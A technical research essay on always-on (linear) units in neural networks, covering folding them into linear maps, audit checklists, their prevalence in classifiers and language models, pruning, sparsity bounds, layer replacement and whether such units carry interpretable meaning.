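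The encoder never produces a negative feature, and Astra found roughly 110 units in each head whose weights and biases are all non-negative. By the earlier sign argument, these units stay on for every possible photograph. Astra folded them together and implemented the resulting map with the K + 1 construction described above. The smallest version has exactly 52 units: the remaining 18 from one head and 17 from the other, 16 new units for the two sets of eight scores, and one new unit that both sets share.

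All 70 scored merges passed, and the merged heads reproduced the original scores up to rounding, with differences of about 0.00003. However, the networks were partly built for this result, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had trained some of the hidden units with non-negative weights. Most versions of the task mentioned this, while two gave a vaguer hint or none. The result shows that folding is reliable when the signs of the weights guarantee that a unit never crosses its nonlinearity, but not how often ordinary training produces such units.

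### A merge without one

In the second task, Case F2, Astra had to merge two specialist classifiers into one network of the same size. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had made each specialist by retraining the last three layers of a common base network on a different set of eight breeds. Only half of the retrained units in each specialist contributed to classifying photographs, so the two contributing halves could fit side by side. In three harder versions, further training made the idle halves respond to artificial images. The merged network could lose at most 4 percentage points of accuracy on each group of breeds, again with a margin for sampling error.

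Without the misleading training, all 10 attempts passed. As the training grew stronger, the number of passes fell to 7, 3 and then 2 out of 10. In the failed attempts, Astra judged the units by their activity on images it had made itself, which also activated the idle halves. It couldn't tell the halves apart, so it compressed both specialists. It assumed without checking that certain ReLU units were always on, merged them into linear maps, and deleted others that looked always off. Then it tested the result on the same artificial images. One merged network agreed with the originals on all 36 of these images, although it had lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on photographs.

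The falling pass rate reflects more than the effect of folding, because the misleading training also made it harder to choose which units to keep. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani isolated the effect in one failed merge, where all 83 units that Astra had folded received negative pre-activations on some photographs. The merged network lost 13.3 points of accuracy on one group of breeds and 7.0 on the other. Restoring only the folded units' ReLUs turned these losses into gains of 1.0 and 0.25 points. Restoring the deleted units did not help. This test covered a single network, but according to language-model annotations of the records, 16 of the 18 scored failures involved merging or deleting units on such a guess.

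The task did not require the guess. Two short programs solve 29 of the 30 instances with misleading training by reading only the weights and keeping the units that retraining changed most. An auditor is also in a better position than Astra was, because auditors usually have real inputs.

Testing on real inputs is not enough if the auditor also used those inputs to choose the linear units. In another WEBench task, Astra had 64 images of handwritten digits and had to compress the first layer of an encoder to rank 24. It used the same images to decide what to keep and to check the result, and the error looked small. On new digits the error was 3 to 20 times as large, and only one of ten attempts passed. Choosing linear units from a sample carries the same risk, particularly when the sample is small or the auditor has adjusted a threshold to fit it.

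### Checklist for accepting a fold

1. The test inputs are real, come from every kind of data that the claim covers, and had no part in choosing the units, the fitted lines or the thresholds.
2. The folded network runs without any mechanism that restores the original activation functions.
3. Scores or probabilities match within a tolerance set in advance, both on average and on the worst inputs.
4. The auditor has calculated each unit's largest error, including its outgoing weights, and has read the inputs that cause the largest ones.
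5. Fixing the group at its average activations does far more damage than folding it.
6. After any change to the list of units, the test starts again on new inputs, because the old ones have now influenced the list.
7. The report of the result states the data distribution and the number of independent documents, since a successful test cannot rule out rare exceptions without a proof.

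## How common linear units are

Always-on units seem rare in trained ReLU language models and more common in some deep classifiers and heavily pruned networks. No published count of linear units appears to exist for the gated models that now dominate. The best evidence would be a count of how often each unit switches, but few studies provide one. Some report the average share of active units, which only sets an upper limit on how many are always on. Others replace a whole layer with a linear map, which is weak evidence about individual units.

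### Single ReLU units in classifiers

The most direct reports come from research on attacks that reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs, where a unit that never switches is an obstacle. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units. They encountered always-on units in their networks only immediately after random initialization. After training, they found some always-off units but no always-on ones. They mention this only in passing, and the observation covers only a few networks.

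Ito and colleagues found the opposite in deeper networks. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units in each hidden layer, five on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, to high accuracy. For each layer, they recorded the lowest probability of being on and the lowest probability of being off among its units. Both fell exponentially with depth, so an attacker would need exponentially many inputs to see the most extreme units switch. But these minimums describe only the most extreme of the 256 units in a layer, so they don't show how many units rarely switch.

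Depth alone can produce such units, even before training. In a very wide ReLU layer with random weights and no biases, two inputs at an angle θ produce outputs whose cosine is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

This is larger than cos θ, so the vectors for different inputs become more alike with every layer. Perpendicular inputs have outputs with a cosine of 0.32 after one layer and 0.81 after seven. A unit in the eighth layer therefore receives a similar vector for every input, and its pre-activation varies less around its mean. If c is the cosine between the vectors entering a layer, a unit's margin (the mean of its pre-activation divided by the standard deviation) is √(c/(1 − c)) times a standard normal variable that depends on its random weights. The table shows how many units have a margin above 4.5 and so are off on at most about three inputs in a million.

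| Hidden layer | Cosine between incoming vectors | Units almost always on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 5.3% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 9.7% |

By symmetry, as many units are almost always off as almost always on. For an untrained layer of 256 units, the calculation predicts about four almost-always-on units at depth eight and 25 at depth 16. This fits the observation by Canales-Martínez and colleagues that always-on units were present before training, though training evidently removed them in those networks. Ito and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.00001, which may have preserved more of the initial pattern, but this explanation is untested.

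Training may also create always-on units. In another experiment, Ito and colleagues used networks trained on MNIST with fourth layers of 64, 128 and 256 units, which contained 1, 2 and 13 always-on units respectively. These made up 1.6% to 5.1% of the layer, far more than the 0.01% calculated for random weights. Ito and colleagues used these networks to test an attack, so they don't show how common such units are in general.

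The share was even lower in ACAS Xu, at 0.2% over the whole input domain. The WEBench networks don't show how common always-on units are after ordinary training, because their designers deliberately trained the networks to have them.

### What an attacker can recover

Ito and colleagues call always-on units *persistent*, and their attack demonstrates rotation freedom from the outside. Since a persistent unit never switches on the inputs the attacker can try, the attacker looks at the next layer instead. Suppose the persistent units have incoming weights A₁, …, Aₖ, and a unit in the next layer gives their activations the weights w₁, …, wₖ. The position of that unit's switching boundary depends on the persistent units only through the sum

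w₁A₁ + … + wₖAₖ.

The attacker can recover this vector up to a scale factor, but not the separate terms that make up the sum. Another unit in the next layer has different weights, so it gives a different sum. With k suitable units, the attacker obtains k vectors that span the same subspace as A₁, …, Aₖ.

For example, suppose two persistent units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two units in the next layer weight their outputs by (2, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker then finds the vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1). These could equally be the incoming weights of the persistent units in a network where each next-layer unit takes input from just one of them. The two networks give the same outputs on every input that keeps both units on.

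Ito and colleagues collected six such vectors for each of the two narrower networks and 15 for the widest. In every case, the number of independent directions among them matched the number of persistent units. The largest angle between the recovered subspace and the true one was about 10⁻⁸. The attacker can use any basis of the subspace as weights, provided the reconstructed units have no ReLU.

The attacker can't ignore these units. When Ito and colleagues left out one persistent unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the weights of the tenth, more data reduced the error only up to a point. A persistent unit is a linear function of its own layer's input, and the clipped outputs of the remaining units generally don't contain that function. The next layer therefore generally can't absorb the unit, contrary to what Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected for almost-always-on units.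 A connection around the layer, like the skip path used for folding, supplies the missing function.

### Pruning can stop units from switching

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network, usually the smallest ones, and often retrains the rest. Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?*, found that this can leave many units always on or always off. They measure how evenly a unit divides its time between the two states by its entropy,

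H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of inputs on which the unit is on. The entropy is 1 if the unit is on half the time and 0 if it never switches. If all units in a ReLU layer have zero entropy, the layer is linear on the data and an engineer can merge it into the next one.

Their method prunes more weights from layers whose average entropy is already low. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 17 ReLU layers, they removed 98.4% of the weights and could then merge three layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.1% to 93.1%. Ordinary pruning to the same level left no layers they could merge. In Swin-T, a vision transformer with GELU units, the method removed seven of 12 layers, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.1%. On a harder image task, removing six layers lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 62.3%.

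A later paper, *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning* (Liao, Quétu and colleagues, 2024), reports entropies for ResNet-18 before pruning. These put an upper limit on how many units were already constant. The lowest average in any layer was 0.647. Because no unit's entropy can exceed 1, at least 64.7% of that layer's units must switch, and at most about 35% never do, including dead ones. The sixth-lowest average was 0.797, so the limit is about 20% in that layer and lower in the 11 layers with higher averages. The true share may be much lower, even zero, because a layer in which every unit is on for one input in six would have almost the same average entropy as the lowest layer.

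After pruning with the improved method, three layers had an average entropy of exactly zero, and accuracy had risen from 91.7% to 92.6%. Seven rounds of ordinary pruning reduced the lowest layer average only to 0.055. Pruning moves many units towards a constant state, but making whole layers linear requires a targeted method.

Liao and colleagues attribute the effect to the shrinking spread of the pre-activations. In their calculation, a unit counts as on only if its pre-activation exceeds a small positive threshold, and pruning makes this less likely. If the threshold were exactly zero, the probability would be one half however many weights were pruned, because shrinking a distribution that is symmetric around zero doesn't change any signs. The bias is a more plausible cause of always-on units. Pruning weights reduces how much the input can move the pre-activation but leaves the bias in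 place, which widens the margin by which a positive bias keeps the unit on.

Some of the resulting units may do nothing useful. If pruning deletes all of a unit's incoming weights, its pre-activation equals its bias, so a unit with a positive bias is always on but has a constant output. A collapsed layer may also consist entirely of dead (always-off) units, as one did in the 2023 study, while another had both always-off and always-on units. The number of collapsed layers therefore doesn't show how many units carry information linearly.

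The method also worked on language models. On three text classification tasks, Liao and colleagues removed three or four of BERT's 12 GELU layers, and accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, they removed three of 32 layers without retraining, and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice history questions went from 33.8% to 36.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so there was little accuracy to lose. Llama's units are also gated, and a gate that keeps the same sign generally doesn't make such a unit linear. For auditors, this means a count of linear units made before pruning may no longer hold afterwards.

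### An upper limit from activation sparsity

In a trained ReLU transformer, most units are off on any given token. This limits how many can be always on. Consider a table with one row per unit and one column per token, and mark every entry where the unit is on. The share of marked entries is both the average activity of a unit and the average share of units active on a token. Always-on units have completely marked rows. If they make up a fraction q of the units, they alone account for a fraction q of the entries, so

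q ≤ average active share.

If the definition allows a unit to be off with probability up to ε, the limit is the average active share divided by 1 − ε, which is almost equal to the average active share when ε is small.

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured the share of nonzero activations in T5-Base, an older language model with 3,072 ReLU units in each MLP layer. The share was about half at the start of training. By the end, it averaged 2.7% across layers, with a range of 1.1% to 12.0%. A layer at the average could therefore contain at most 82 always-on units. The limit is 33 for the sparsest layer and 368 for the densest.

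Li and colleagues then checked whether a small group of always-on units accounted for the remaining activity. They ran the model on 409,600 token positions from 800 passages of web text and counted how often each unit in the first encoder layer was on. The most active units were on about half the time, and 93.5% of units were on less than 10% of the time. No units were dead, since even the least active one was on at about 0.001% of positions. The layer had no always-on units, although its average activity would have allowed for some. The other layers behaved similarly.

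Newer ReLU models are also sparse. *BitSparse* (2026) examined two models that use squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7% of activations were zero, so at most 7.3% of units can be always on. The share of zeros varied little between batches of text and never fell below 91.8%. In the other model, which has 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training, which gives a limit of 18%. Both limits are averages over layers, and a single layer may exceed them.

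Even an always-on squared ReLU unit needs a margin of about 7 to be linear within a 1% tolerance, if its pre-activation is normally distributed. The share of linear units is therefore probably well below the limit.

Larger models may have an even smaller share of always-on units. When Li and colleagues varied the size of T5, deeper and wider versions had a smaller share of active units. In a 32-layer version, many middle layers had less than 1% nonzero activations. Wider models had more active units in absolute terms, so the upper limit on the number of always-on units per layer rises with width, although the limit on their share falls.

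This method does not work for GELU and SiLU, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore studied how well models tolerate sparser activations, and found that the potential for sparsity grows with model size. This finding doesn't limit the number of near-linear units, because a GELU unit whose pre-activation stays close to zero is nearly linear even though its outputs are small enough that an engineer might safely set them to zero.

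### Replacing whole layers

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (March 2026), Peter Balogh replaced whole MLP layers in language models, one at a time, with linear maps. Balogh recorded each layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then used ridge regression, a form of least squares with a small penalty on large weights, to fit the matrix and constant that best predicted the outputs. Balogh then measured the modified model's perplexity on other text. The study used two versions of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, all with GELU units.

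| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 23 of 24 | Layer 8: +1.6% | Layer 23: +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 of 36 | Layer 5: +0.38% | Layer 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 5 of 12 | Layer 5: +8.6% | Layer 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 6 of 24 | Layer 12: +3.1% | Layer 6: +28.6% |
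| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 6 of 16 | Layer 6: +7.4% | Layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 of 32 | Layer 10: +1.9% | Layer 0: +513.2% |

The percentages are increases in perplexity. An increase of 0.38% takes GPT-2 Large from 30.6 to about 30.7, which is barely noticeable, while an increase of 513% takes Pythia-2.8B from 17.7 to about 109. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase is less than 4% for each of layers 7 to 15 and larger for the first and last few layers. The model family also matters, since no layer in GPT-2 Large has a large increase. Balogh suggests that this is partly because GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP while Pythia runs them in parallel, but the families also differ in other ways.

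Linear approximations may do somewhat less harm than measured, because 10,000 tokens are not many for fitting the maps. Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 input coordinates per layer, and each output needs a weight for every one. Under standard assumptions, the fitted map's squared error on new tokens is about a third larger than that of the best possible linear map. For GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 coordinates, it is about 15% larger.

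A layer need not consist of linear units for a linear map to replace it with little increase in perplexity. The layer's nonlinear part may be small compared with the residual stream to which the model adds it, so even a poor approximation may do little damage. Balogh considers this a possible explanation for the middle layers. Replacing the layer's output with its average would help to test it. If that raised perplexity by 2% and the linear map raised it by 1.6%, the map would have preserved only a fifth of the layer's measured effect.

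The nonlinear parts of different units can also cancel, even without exact pairs such as relu(z) − relu(−z). Suppose many ReLU units have the same outgoing weights, and their pre-activations are jointly normal with mean zero, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.1. Each unit is off half the time and has a linear share of 73%. Its output is the sum of a linear part, z/2, and a nonlinear part, |z|/2. The covariance between two units is 0.025 for their linear parts but only about 0.0008 for their nonlinear parts. These covariances dominate the variance of a large sum, so the linear share of the sum approaches 97%. A linear map can therefore replace the group quite accurately even though none of its units is close to linear.

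Third, the nonlinearity may matter on only a few tokens, an effect that an average over all tokens would hide. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss on the median token by 0.003. On one token in 20, it raised the loss by at least 0.45, which means the model's probability for the correct next token fell by more than a third.

An auditor can't easily list the affected tokens in advance. In one set of Wikipedia articles, Balogh identified 221 token types for which replacing layer 12 with a linear map made predictions noticeably worse on average. Of these, 149 occurred often enough in other Wikipedia articles to test again. The replacement still made predictions noticeably worse for only 47 of them, and it improved predictions for 40. The need for nonlinearity depends mainly on context, so a unit that looks linear on particular words may behave differently when those words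 appear elsewhere.

The errors also accumulate across layers. Replacing 12 middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%. If each replacement had independently raised it by 2.5%, the total would have been about 34%. Retraining can repair much of the damage. Balogh replaced four middle layers with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model further, which lowered perplexity to 13.5% below its original value, compared with 14.8% below for the unmodified model after the same amount of training. The improvement therefore came from the extra training. The result shows that the rest of the model can compensate for four linear layers, not that the units in those layers were linear to begin with.

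### Gated models and the missing count

By the averaging argument, at most 2.7% and 5.0% of gates in the two small SwiGLU models that Ge and colleagues trained can have a pre-activation above 0.88 on every token. Gates that stay constant at a lower value could be more common.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, plotted the gate's pre-activation against the value for one gated unit in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Most of the strong activations had a positive gate, and the value was positive about as often as negative. They also estimated the input direction that each of 300 units from three layers responds to when strongly active. On average, this direction was close to the sum of the value and gate weights when the value was positive, and to their difference when it was negative.

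A linear unit would respond to the same direction on every input, so these units typically behave like products when they are strongly active. But a few linear units could go unnoticed in averages over 300, and the analysis excluded weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied which directions units respond to and did not count how many units have constant gates.

One pass over a sample of text would be enough for a first count of linear units. For each unit, a program would keep running sums of the gate's pre-activation g, the value u and the output f(g)u, and of their squares and pairwise products. These nine sums and the number of tokens determine the best affine approximation to the output in terms of g and u, and the share of output variance it explains. Two more sums, of f(g) and its square, show whether the gate is nearly constant. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 units (32 layers of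 14,336), so the sums would take about 40 megabytes in double precision.

A second pass over new documents would look for exceptions. The program would keep each unit's fitted function fixed and record the largest deviation from it, multiplied by the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector. About 16,000 independent documents are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence for all such units together, that each unit with no exceptions in the sample has them in at most 0.1% of documents. This sample size includes the correction for testing many units at once.

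The first few token positions need separate treatment. Language models often produce extremely large activations there, and a few of these can dominate a unit's variance. If they lie near a straight line, they make the unit look linear even when it is strongly curved on all other tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski discard the first two positions of each passage when they evaluate their replacement models. Researchers counting linear units could report results with and without those positions.

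Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts, so a unit's linearity can be defined over all tokens or only over those its expert receives. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, each layer has 256 such experts and uses eight of them per token. A unit contributes nothing on tokens its expert doesn't receive, so it can't be linear over all tokens unless its output is zero throughout. It could still be linear on the tokens its expert does receive, but an average expert receives only one token in 32, so testing this requires a correspondingly larger sample. Each layer also has one shared expert with 512 units that processes every token. The ordinary definition applies to those units if nothing else switches or rescales their output.

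The researcher should test the program before the count, for example by fixing the gates of a few hundred units at constant values and confirming that the program flags exactly these units as newly linear. Running it on an untrained model of the same design would show how many linear units exist before training. For each layer, the published result should give the number of units above each of several thresholds of linear share and how much of the layer's output those units account for. It should list nearly dead units separately.

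## Whether single linear units can still carry meaning

Individual linear units may still carry meaning, even though rotation freedom means that a network's function doesn't single out any axes within a group of them. Training reaches only one of the many sets of weights that compute the same function, and it may favour sets in which each unit tracks something recognizable. Whether it does is an empirical question, and experimental results so far are mixed.

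Most of the evidence comes from experiments on coordinates that have no activation function, such as those of the residual stream. These coordinates can be mixed like always-on units, but they don't need bias shifts. Nobody appears to have published the same experiments on always-on units inside a ReLU layer.

### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations for units that seem to detect a single concept, such as lamps. Most directions in a layer might correspond to recognizable concepts, in which case other axes would be just as interpretable as the units. Alternatively, training might align concepts with individual units.

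Their method compares each unit of an image network with 1,197 labelled concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. It marks the image regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions labelled with each concept. The score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and a layer's total is the number of different concepts its units detect.

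Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They then multiplied the activations by a random rotation matrix and scored the 256 mixtures in the same way. The mixtures detected 80% fewer concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could apply the inverse and the network would classify every image as before.

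This is good evidence that training aligned concepts with these units, but they are ReLU units that switch. Part of the fall may also be due to the shape of ReLU activations, which are often zero and occasionally high. A mixture of hundreds of these units is high wherever any of several units is high, so the top 0.5% of its activations may cover parts of many concepts.

The score has other limits. If the two regions are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area to reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. A unit that consistently detects something outside the list of concepts still scores badly. Labels can also be wrong. For last-layer units that human raters found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted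 37% and 82%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) add in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that the method's labels fit textures less well than objects and other high-level concepts.

### The same count without an activation function

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* repeated the experiment on three image classifiers. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after adding each block's output to the running sum. The second was a ResNet-50 without this ReLU, which still classified 76.1% of images correctly. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at this point.

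| Network | Activation function on the rotated coordinates | Interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU | 80% fewer concepts |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | About the same number |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

This is the pattern one would expect if the activation function is what ties concepts to units. However, the two networks without it had far fewer interpretable units in any basis. Their original axes were no better than random ones, but they had so few interpretable units that switching to random axes could not have lowered the count by much.

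The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. Perhaps a few coordinates with very large values matched concepts, and the rotation spread these coordinates over many mixtures. The number of interpretable units would then rise without the layer representing anything new. Counting distinct concepts, as Bau and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

### Whether later layers can undo a rotation

Rotating a layer's outputs leaves the network's computation unchanged, so these counts only show which directions match labels. To test whether the computation depends on the axes, researchers rotate the pre-activations instead. Brown and colleagues did this to successive layers of an image classifier, and retraining could not repair the damage. Rotating and freezing one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, and raised it more in deeper layers.

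In a similar classifier, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* compared random rotations of a frozen layer with random reorderings and positive rescalings of its units, which a ReLU layer permits. After 50 epochs of retraining, the loss of accuracy was much smaller for the reordered and rescaled layers, so the damage comes from mixing units before the nonlinearity rather than from any large change to a frozen layer.

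A group of linear units should behave differently, because the next layer can cancel its rotation exactly without any retraining.

Even where the axes matter to the computation, training doesn't always arrive at the same ones. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights and matched their units one to one as closely as possible. The average correlation between matched units hardly changed as the networks became up to 32 times wider, and at most widths it was lower than between two untrained networks. So a concept that has its own unit in one network may be spread over several units in another.

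### Specialized units without an output nonlinearity

The best evidence that axes can be special without an activation function comes from neuroscience. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used the activations of image models to predict brain scans of a person looking at photographs. They kept only the small percentage of units that contributed most to the prediction, refitted the predictive model and tested it on new data. They repeated this with random rotations of the layer and with its principal components, the axes along which activations vary most. With all units, the three versions predict equally well, so any difference between the small subsets shows how much of the useful information is concentrated in a few units.

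In many of the models, a few original units predicted the scans better than the same number of randomly rotated ones. This was true even of some transformers whose layer outputs have no activation function, where the original units could do as well as the principal components. Among vision transformers with the same architecture, those that learned from image captions or unlabelled images had more specialized units than those that learned to classify labelled images.

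Architecture alone can't explain that difference, so training can evidently make some axes special when the function does not. But the scans came from one person, and predicting brain activity is different from representing a nameable concept. A few coordinates with very large variance could also produce this result, since principal components likewise concentrate variance in as few axes as possible.

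### How the optimizer favours the axes

Robinson and Bonner mention the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, as a leading explanation. Researchers came to suspect it because a few coordinates of the residual stream in language models take values up to 20 times as large as any other. This is puzzling because if the axes were arbitrary, large features would be spread over all coordinates.

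In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied this in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They measured the kurtosis of each activation vector's coordinates, which is high when a few values are extreme and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

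High kurtosis shows that the axes are not arbitrary, but it gives little information about most of them, because a single large coordinate can produce it. If 1,279 coordinates have standard normal values and one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Replacing layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rounding errors were also unlikely to be the cause, because rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss. In another model, they applied the same fixed rotation whenever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. The model performed as well as before, but the extreme values appeared in the coordinates used inside the layers instead of those of the residual stream. When every read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. This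 left Adam, a widely used optimizer, as the most likely cause.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with two optimizers. With Adam, the kurtosis exceeded that of a normal distribution by more than 100. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, it stayed close to that of a normal distribution, although the model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

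Adam depends on the axes because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. On the first step, only the sign of each gradient affects the update, so if two weights have gradients 3 and 1, Adam changes both by the same amount. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients are 2.83 and −1.41, and Adam again takes steps of equal size, but in opposite directions. In the original axes, this update changes only the first weight. Gradient descent changes the original weights in the ratio 3 to 1 whichever axes are used.

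Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which optimizers have this dependence when a model multiplies two weight matrices, as a linear group does with B and A. Let G be the gradient of one matrix, with one column for each coordinate that the two matrices share. A rule that uses only the current gradient respects rotations exactly when its update has the form

H(GGᵀ)G,

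where H can be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. A rotation Q turns G into GQ but leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the update rotates along with the weights. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, respects rotations, and so do the optimizers Muon and Shampoo. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not.

Singh tested this with pairs of small transformers that started out computing the same function. Their query and key weights, which attention multiplies together, differed only by a rotation. After one step with Adam, the outputs of the two models differed about ten thousand times as much as the outputs of two models whose starting weights differed very slightly. By the end of training, the products of the query and key weights were 56% apart, so the models no longer differed only by a rotation. With stochastic gradient descent, the rotated models differed no more than numerical noise would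 explain.

If a group of always-on units can be rotated and stay on without a bias shift, then rotating their initial weights only rotates their trained weights under gradient descent. (A bias shift would change the gradients of the outgoing weights.) If the random initial weights have no preferred direction, the trained axes have none on average either, so a unit matches a concept only by chance. But this assumes that the units stay on throughout training. A unit that used to switch on and off may have aligned with a concept then and kept its direction after it stopped switching.

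Adam has no such guarantee, and its results may also depend on the coordinates of the data. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) points out that rotating the data amounts to rotating the parameters of a feedforward network.

Training that favors the axes does not necessarily align them with concepts, though. The modified ResNet-50 was trained using gradient descent with momentum, and its count stayed flat under rotation, as Singh's result would suggest. ConvNeXt's standard training recipe uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, yet its original units matched concepts less often than rotated ones did. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

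### Weight penalties and energy costs

Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, is the same for every rotation of the axes, and Singh notes that adding it doesn't change which optimizers preserve this symmetry. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights does depend on the rotation. In the earlier example with two linear units, these values add up to 5 in the original axes and to 5.66 after the 45-degree rotation, excluding biases. Such a penalty favours axes in which many weights are zero, whether or not these axes correspond to concepts.

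Penalizing activations can single out meaningful axes under the right conditions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) assume that n hidden variables generate the data. Each variable is non-negative and follows an exponential distribution whose rate depends on the example's class. All classes are equally common and have the same entropy. The network has exactly n output units with non-negative activations and predicts the class as well as possible. Zhou and Klindt prove that, if the total variance within classes is fixed, the network with the smallest average squared activation has one unit for each variable, and each unit's activation is a positive multiple of its variable.

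If the output units are ReLUs, they are always on, because an exponentially distributed variable is positive with probability one. The theorem therefore applies to the kind of unit in question here. The proof has three main steps:

1. Optimal prediction requires the activations to be an invertible linear function Az of the hidden variables z.
2. The activations can't be negative for any z, so A has no negative entries.
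3. The average squared activation equals a constant plus a positive multiple of AⱼᵢAⱼₖ for every pair of variables i and k that unit j mixes. These terms vanish only if each unit uses a single variable.

For example, take two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 1 and variance 1. Units equal to z₁ and z₂ have a total average squared activation of 4. The mixtures 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ have the same total variance but higher means, so the total average squared activation rises to 5.92.

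In simulations with five hidden variables, Zhou and Klindt used weight decay to keep activations small and measured how strongly each unit correlated with its matching variable. Three of ten networks trained without weight decay reached an average correlation of at least 0.9 within a million steps, compared with all ten networks trained with the strongest weight decay tested.

Networks without a ReLU on their output reached 0.968 at the same weight decay. Since weight decay penalizes all rotations of a linear output layer equally, something else must have favoured the axes. AdamW, the optimizer Zhou and Klindt used, is a plausible cause, and repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent would test this.

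The result depends heavily on the hidden variables being non-negative. When the simulation reversed the sign of each value with probability 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.77, and at probability 0.5 to 0.05. The theorem also requires exactly as many units as variables. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap to be that real data may not come from such a sparse process. The theorem thus proves that always-on units can each represent one concept, but gives no reason to expect this in a particular language model.

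### The influence of neighbouring layers

A layer without an activation function may also take on the axes of a layer that has one. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared image autoencoders that differed only in their activation function. Some used ordinary tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately. The others used

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖,

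which changes the length of a vector but not its direction, and so treats all directions alike.

Bird examined a layer of 18 units with no activation function before it. In all five networks with ordinary tanh, the activation vectors formed dense clusters, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them. In the five networks with the other function, the vectors stayed more evenly spread. During training, the number of vectors close to the planes spanned by pairs of axes rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed at about 2,000 with the other function. This adds to the earlier experiment, in which Bird moved the special directions away from the coordinate axes and the clusters moved with them.

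The activation function therefore affected the layer before it, because gradients pass back through it during training. This effect may not extend fully to linear units. Rotating a layer's coordinates changes the function if a tanh acts directly on them, but the outputs of a linear group pass through a weight matrix first, and that matrix can undo the rotation.

Later layers can also take on the axes of earlier ones. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared frozen copies of their first few blocks but otherwise started from different random weights. In ConvNeXt models and vision transformers, sharing two blocks was enough to make the remaining units correspond much more closely between the paired networks. Brown and colleagues suggest that residual connections may help align the later layers with the early ones. A linear unit in such a network could inherit a meaningful direction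 from units that do cross their nonlinearity.

### Matching a concept and being separate in the computation

A unit can carry meaning in two senses. It may correlate with a concept better than other directions in its group do, or the computation may depend on that unit in particular, so that no mixture of it with other units could replace it. In Zhou and Klindt's theorem, each unit correlates perfectly with one variable, but the classifier would make the same predictions from invertible mixtures of the units if its weights were adjusted to match. Single linear units are therefore not necessarily meaningless, but evidence of their meaning has to come from something other than the function the network computes.

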